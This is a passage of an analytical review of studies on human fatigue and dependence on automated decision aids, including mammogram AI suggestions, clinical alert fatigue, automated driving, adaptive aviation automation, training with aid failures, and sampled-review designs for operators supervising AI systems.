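Research on radiologists includes a much better measure of dependence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

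Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This is strong evidence of over-dependence, but the review mentions no measure of fatigue. The errors began to appear after the radiologists had seen only ten mammograms, so they evidently didn't need to work a long shift before they would follow wrong suggestions.

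A study of ordinary emergency work shows why comparing shifts would not be enough. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* examined how often junior radiologists' reports needed correction. Earlier research had found more errors late in long shifts, but here the correction rate was slightly lower at night than by day, although the difference was not reliable. The radiologists produced about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. The night staff may therefore have been less overloaded than the day staff, and possibly better rested.

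Neither study had everything needed to test the end-of-shift claim. Researchers would have to combine the two studies' strengths by spreading suggestions of known accuracy across real shifts and collecting ratings of engagement and distress at several points.

### Alert fatigue is not active fatigue

Alert fatigue is a learned tendency to ignore frequent warnings, and a person can have it without being tired. A doctor who has dismissed hundreds of irrelevant drug warnings may dismiss the next one even on the first morning back from a holiday. Active fatigue, by contrast, should ease with rest.

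Researchers often infer alert fatigue from how often people override warnings. Using alert fatigue to explain the overrides is then circular. Overriding an alert may also be correct, so a high override rate doesn't by itself prove under-dependence.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether alert fatigue arises because clinicians have too much information to sort through or because they gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

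The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year did not accept a smaller share. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but it did not.

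People seem to become desensitised to some alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Limited time could explain much of the 30% drop. The median number of reminders was 3.2 per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only a fixed number, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24% (1 − 3.2 ÷ 4.2), which is within the estimate's margin of error (18% to 40%). The clinician would be acting on as many reminders as before, without being more tired or dismissive.

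Ancker and colleagues measured acceptance but not fatigue. Visits per year is a crude measure of workload, because it doesn't show how busy a clinician was when an alert appeared or how long they had been working. The finding that it made no difference is therefore weak evidence about active fatigue.

The New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of their drug alerts, whereas most medical students in the laboratory prescribing study obeyed a false alarm. A typical clinician received almost a thousand drug alerts a year, while the students saw only a few and had little time to learn that most could be ignored. People who over-depend on alerts in a short experiment may therefore come to dismiss them habitually at work, for reasons that have little to do with active or passive fatigue. The clinician's role also seems to matter, since nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians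 to accept a drug alert.

Hospital staff who monitor patients behave similarly. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30. Frequent false alerts led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and some staff deliberately switched alarms off.

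Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. They also mentioned time pressure and information overload, so alert fatigue and active fatigue can share some causes. But one participant said that staff did not rely on their system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". People may find an alert easy to ignore once they have stopped expecting anything useful from it.

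This distinction casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' suggestion that alert fatigue made doctors in their colonoscopy study respond less to the aid's prompts as the day went on. If doctors had learned to disregard the prompts, they should have disregarded them the next morning too, but the aid's benefit was largest in the first few procedures of the day. If the decline is real, it looks more like the result of tiredness or time pressure, which a night's rest or a new schedule would relieve.

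### Train drivers, drone inspectors and motorists

Train drivers are probably susceptible to passive fatigue. On partly automated trains, the system controls acceleration and braking while the driver operates the doors, watches the line and steps in if something goes wrong. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six others on a real track in Germany. Each drove for 15 minutes, did a demanding memory task for an hour and then drove for another 15 minutes.

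Average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the real track. None of the study's statistical tests was significant. On the second drive, the drivers sounded the horn faster at orange targets beside the track, perhaps because they had practised or because driving was a welcome change from the memory task.

Bosch and colleagues were mainly interested in passive fatigue, but an hour of hard memory work seems more likely to cause active fatigue. A sleepiness rating can't show which kind the drivers had. The experiment also did not measure dependence on automation, and the drivers had little to depend on because they controlled the speed themselves on the real track.

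Bosch and colleagues also describe older research on devices that require train drivers to press a pedal or button regularly to prove they are awake. Drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they keep doing it correctly even after they stop paying proper attention. The same could happen to someone who approves an aid's recommendations all day. A complete record of approvals would show that the person was present, but not that they had checked the recommendations.

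Bosch and colleagues base their expectations about passive fatigue partly on simulated car driving. Figalová's test-track experiment used a real car but did not measure how well drivers caught the car's mistakes. On public roads, drivers choose when to turn automation on. If they mostly use it on dull motorways or when they are already tired, drowsiness could lead them to use automation as well as result from it.

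In *Building Safer Drone Operations*, Ley and Carnaroli (2026) write that a 2025 Clemson University dissertation by Snowil Lopes found that monotony and intense work caused "substantial fatigue" even in fairly short shifts. The dissertation's four studies instead examined how fatigue and the reliability of two AI-equipped inspection drones affected people's trust, workload and errors.

Fatigued operators trusted the drones less and reported a higher workload. But none of the studies found a statistically significant difference in errors between fatigued and non-fatigued operators. Lower drone reliability also reduced trust and, in two of the studies, led to more errors. Skin conductance, skin temperature and pupil size helped distinguish fatigued operators from others.

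These results concern whether operators were fatigued and don't distinguish active from passive fatigue. Trust ratings and error counts don't measure dependence either, because trust ratings predict behaviour poorly and the same number of errors could come from accepting false defect reports or from rejecting correct ones. Ley and Carnaroli also attribute almost the same statement about short shifts to a separate review of machine learning, so they may have credited the dissertation with that review's finding.

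### People who supervise AI systems

Office workers now supervise AI tools too, and some say it exhausts them. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies and defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and the risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

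ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the share at 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. Workers described a "buzzing feeling", mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. The researchers linked the condition to more errors and a greater intention to quit.

The definition suggests active fatigue, because it refers to demands that exceed a person's capacity. But it covers both using and overseeing AI, so someone managing five agents at once and someone tired by hours of dull checking could both have answered yes. Respondents also reported whether they had ever had the experience, so 14% is not the share fatigued on a typical day. Because the definition names AI as the cause, respondents had to judge whether AI or something else at work had tired them.

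The survey findings do not show whether tired workers depend more on AI, because the extra errors may not have come from accepting wrong output.

The reports of slower decisions suggest that these workers are not approving everything without looking, because doing so should make them faster. An alarm triggered by shorter reviews, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes, might not detect them. However, the same person could spend a long time on a few decisions and approve the rest without looking. To find out, employers would need to record how long each review took and whether the approved work was correct.

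People who supervise many agents also differ from other workers. Axios describes them as early adopters and the people most excited about the technology, and Julie Bedard says her team had noticed the problem in people regarded as high performers. They may take on more work of every kind, so the survey can't show that supervising AI caused their fatigue.

### What changes over a working day

None of these studies measured both the kind of fatigue people had and how much they depended on an aid. Adding a questionnaire to an ordinary shift would help but would not be enough to separate fatigue from everything else that changes during the day.

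The patients may differ between early and late sessions, for example. The Wuhan trials randomly assigned patients to different kinds of help, but not to times of day. In early sessions, 64% of patients came for screening, compared with 56% in late sessions, when more came because doctors were investigating a possible problem. Lu and colleagues adjusted for this and several other differences, but they could adjust only for what the hospital had recorded. Their analysis did not include how well the doctors had slept.

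A change in cases can look like a change in dependence. Suppose that a radiologist accepts 95% of an AI system's right suggestions and 40% of its wrong ones all day long. In the morning most scans are routine and the system is right 90% of the time. In the evening more scans are difficult emergencies and it is right 75% of the time. Then, with invented numbers,

morning acceptance rate = 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5%

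evening acceptance rate = 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 40% = 81.3%.

The hospital might wrongly conclude that fatigue had made the radiologist less dependent on the system. If it counted accepted mistakes instead, which had risen from 4% of all cases to 10%, it might wrongly conclude that the radiologist had become more dependent. In fact, the radiologist treated right and wrong suggestions in the same way all day.

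The hospital could avoid this error if it knew which suggestions were wrong, but it often does not. A biopsy may eventually settle a suspicious case, but a case that both the doctor and the aid consider normal may get no further tests. For example, if a tired doctor and a detection aid both miss an adenoma, the hospital records a normal colonoscopy.

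## Tests of measures against each kind of fatigue

Reducing the workload would give the overloaded drone operator more time to look at each vehicle, but it would leave the operator at the quiet screen with even less to keep him awake. May and Baldwin (2009) argued in *Driver fatigue* that how well technology works against driver fatigue depends on the cause and type of the fatigue. In their view, fatigue from lack of sleep resists most interventions, while technology was proving effective against fatigue from overload or underload.

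Matthews and colleagues likewise advise matching the remedy to the kind of fatigue. For passive fatigue, their options include regulating the level of automation and selecting people who resist fatigue, but they want these options tested carefully before anyone adopts them.

A measure against fatigue can also make people more alert without making them less dependent on an automated aid. An alert person can still accept a wrong recommendation, and most experiments on these measures did not record whether participants did.

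### Games, phone calls and text messages

A second task could occupy a driver who has too little to do while the car drives itself. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) reports a test of this with 180 drivers in a simulator. For 40 minutes, a third drove manually, a third steered while the simulator controlled the speed, and a third used full automation. Within each group, 20 people answered trivia questions, 20 talked to the experimenter on a hands-free phone about a close call they had once had, and 20 did neither. The trivia and calls filled two ten-minute periods, and the second ended when everyone switched to manual driving. About two minutes later, a van pulled out in front of the car.

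Matthews describes a similar experiment in which drivers typed or spoke replies to text messages during the automated drive. In *The Relationship Between Cell Phone Use And Management Of Driver Fatigue* (Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer, 2017), a phone conversation instead began just after drivers had taken back control, so that the emergency happened during the call.

| Second task | Effect on mood and fatigue | Effect on steering | Effect on emergency braking after automation |
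|---|---|---|---|
| Answering text messages during automation | More distress and less engagement, especially with typing | – | Faster |
| Trivia or phone call during the drive | Less tiredness and a smaller loss of engagement | Steadier | None |
| Phone call after taking over | More worry about unrelated matters | Steadier | None |

The tasks that made drivers feel better did not speed their braking, and the one task that did speed it was stressful. Answering messages also slowed the emergency response of people who had been driving normally, so it would be a poor general remedy for tired drivers.

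One reason for the mismatch may be that something other than tiredness slowed the drivers. In the 2023 experiment, automation delayed braking without making people more tired than manual driving did. Of the 120 drivers who had used either form of automation, 23 never braked, compared with 3 of the 60 who had driven manually. Relieving tiredness might not address the cause of that difference.

Whether a task is visual or spoken may also matter. The 2023 article describes an earlier simulator study in which a touchscreen quiz led to faster initial braking than a monotonous monitoring task, although drivers felt just as sleepy. The quiz and the text messages were visual, while the trivia game and phone calls used only speech. But the article, unlike Matthews, describes the text-message experiment as a comparison of texting with spoken conversation, and reports that both prevented slow braking.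 If that description is right, talking helped in one experiment and not in the other, and the difference between visual and spoken tasks explains less of the results.

The call after takeover also made passively fatigued drivers less aware of how badly they were performing, and drivers who feel more alert than they are have less reason to take a break.

Another option is to make the main task more interesting. Chong and Baldwin describe a system that turned manual driving into a game and rewarded good steering and hazard avoidance. Drivers became fatigued later, kept their lane better and were less prone to accidents. People supervising an aid might similarly be rewarded for catching its mistakes, but a test with manual drivers can't show whether that would work.

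None of these experiments gave people recommendations to accept or reject. The 2023 experiment came closest, because about every ten minutes a symbol on the screen indicated that the automation had failed, and the driver had to press the turn signal. Comparing how many of these symbols drivers missed with and without a second task would have been a rough test of complacency, but the reported results cover fatigue, steering and the emergency instead.

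That missing comparison is a concern because, in the flight-simulation experiments on complacency, people missed the automation's failures mainly when they had other tasks to do. A trivia game is another task, so it could keep an underloaded operator awake but also make him less likely to check the aid.

### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person's estimated workload gets too high and hands them back when it gets too low. In principle, one system could therefore protect against both overload and underload.

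Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied how the handover should work. They had 24 US Army aviators track a target, manage fuel, watch for warning lights and answer radio messages. The software estimated the aviators' workload from the combination of tasks under way, rather than measuring it directly. It then either switched the automation of a task on or off by itself (forced handover) or only suggested the change by colouring a switch red or green (voluntary handover). The researchers also either showed or hid a panel with the estimated workload and the system's thresholds.

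Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four conditions. The automation scored about 80% on most tasks.

| | Panel hidden, forced | Panel hidden, voluntary | Panel visible, forced | Panel visible, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking score | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
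| Anticipation of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the visible panel increased workload, and recommend hiding it and letting aviators choose whether to hand over. Their evidence for voluntary handovers is fairly consistent. Aviators understood the situation better and did much better on the radio task when handovers were voluntary.

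The case against the panel is much weaker. Workload ratings barely differed. The statistical effect came mostly from multitasking and the warning lights. Both were worse with the panel according to the article's text, but the printed averages are better with the panel visible, as the multitasking row shows. The same contradiction appears for anticipation. Unless the averages contain an error, they favor showing the panel.

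Vogl and colleagues also infer trust from where the aviators looked. After voluntary handovers, aviators spent less time looking at the fuel task while the automation ran it. The researchers interpret this as better-calibrated reliance, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation performs the task imperfectly. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to count the automation errors that the aviators missed.

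The experiment also doesn't show that adaptive automation relieves active fatigue. Every condition used it, so there was no comparison with ordinary automation or with no automation. The aviators had slept an average of 7.6 hours and worked in ten-minute blocks. Because the software estimated workload from the tasks alone, it would give the same estimate for the same tasks in the first minute of a shift and in the eighth hour. A system meant to respond to fatigue would need information about the person or how long they had been working.

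### Training with the aid's mistakes

The best evidence about accepting wrong advice comes from studies of training. Researchers in Berlin used the life-support simulation from the night-work experiment to test whether people check an aid more carefully once they have seen it fail. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) summarise the first results in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking properly.

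Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured the effect on commission errors in a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*. They trained 88 engineering students to find faults by hand and warned them all to check the aid's diagnoses. Half the students then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed it.

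| | After 5 correct diagnoses (30 minutes) | After 20 correct diagnoses (2 hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier mistake | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early mistake cut the rate of commission errors by about three-quarters, but this result is based on only 11 errors. A two-sided Fisher exact test gives p ≈ 0.049. If one fewer student in the first group had followed the wrong diagnosis, p would have been about 0.09.

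The records of what students checked support the result. Among those who worked for two hours, students who had met the early mistake opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted throughout the session. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after half an hour and five of 44 after two hours, so there is no sign here that longer supervision increased over-dependence. But the students had short breaks, and the researchers did not measure fatigue.

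Seeing an aid fail seems to make people more alert only to the kind of mistake they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some students with an aid that silently missed two of ten faults, and told others only that it might fail. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been told failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in training. At the next missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned nearly as much from a single failure. Yet when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the 23 students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

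*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that claim if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing the right kind of failure reduced commission errors, but many people who received only a warning still followed bad advice.

Training may do less for someone whose attention has drifted. In Reichenbach's experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to check it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking in what they meant. In a separate experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had also checked everything. People who caught the mistake spent longer on the contradictory readings, while those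 who missed it did not slow down. A passively fatigued operator could keep checking out of habit without noticing anything wrong.

Seeing the aid fail also lowered students' trust, which never recovered to the level of the group that had seen no early failure. Lower trust is useful if people accept too much of the aid's advice. But the drone operators in the overload and monotony experiments more often erred by rejecting good advice, and this kind of training could make that worse.

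### More prominent recommendations

If tired operators stop consulting an aid, as task-shedding implies, a larger or brighter recommendation might keep them using it. The drone experiments did not test this, because none of them varied how prominent the recommendation was. The aid in the tank task already drew red squares on the picture, but students still followed it less over time.

Greater prominence could also increase commission errors. Suppose it raises operators' acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by 10 percentage points each. By the formula from the illustration with sixty decisions, the share of correct decisions would then rise by (2r − 1) × 10 points, where r is the aid's reliability. The gain would be 7.3 points with an 86.7% reliable aid and 2 points with a 60% reliable one, despite the additional commission errors.

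Two experiments provide some evidence on what an aid should display. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots performed worse with wrong information from either aid than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended an action. In Manzey's own comparison of three aids, however, commission errors did not depend on how much the aid did beyond giving a diagnosis.

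*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a study of security analysts working with language models. The study recommends showing people evidence instead of recommendations. This might help an operator who is still willing to judge for himself, but it could just give an overloaded operator more to read.

### Required review of sampled cases

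Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarine crews who review an AI system's analysis of cyber threats. It would estimate the crew's workload from the submarine's data. For example, more than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high load. When load is high, the system would handle more of the low-value alerts itself and pass on only the riskiest, while in quiet periods it would give the operator more to review.

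They recognise that an operator who sees fewer cases may start approving the rest without thinking. They therefore want the system to periodically require human review of a sample of cases, and to record everything it handles alone. They have not tested the design. Its main assumption is that the submarine's data can predict when people review badly, which they describe as a hypothesis.

The choice of cases to review would matter. Suppose an operator must fully review 6 cases picked at random from 60, and the aid is wrong on 8 of the 60. There is a 41% chance that the six include none of its mistakes, and the review would then only give the operator more experience of the aid being right. Adding cases with known mistakes would solve this and also let the employer measure how often people accept wrong recommendations. The operator would need to learn the right answer afterwards, because they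 would learn nothing from a mistake they missed.

Conklin and colleagues expect required reviews to keep operators alert partly by making the automation's reliability less constant. The 1992 flight-simulation experiment supports this indirectly, since people caught far more failures when the software's reliability kept changing. But the software in that experiment did fail more often at times, whereas a required review changes only what the operator has to do. A review can make a tired person open the evidence, but this does not always seem to be enough, given the Berlin students who checked everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis.
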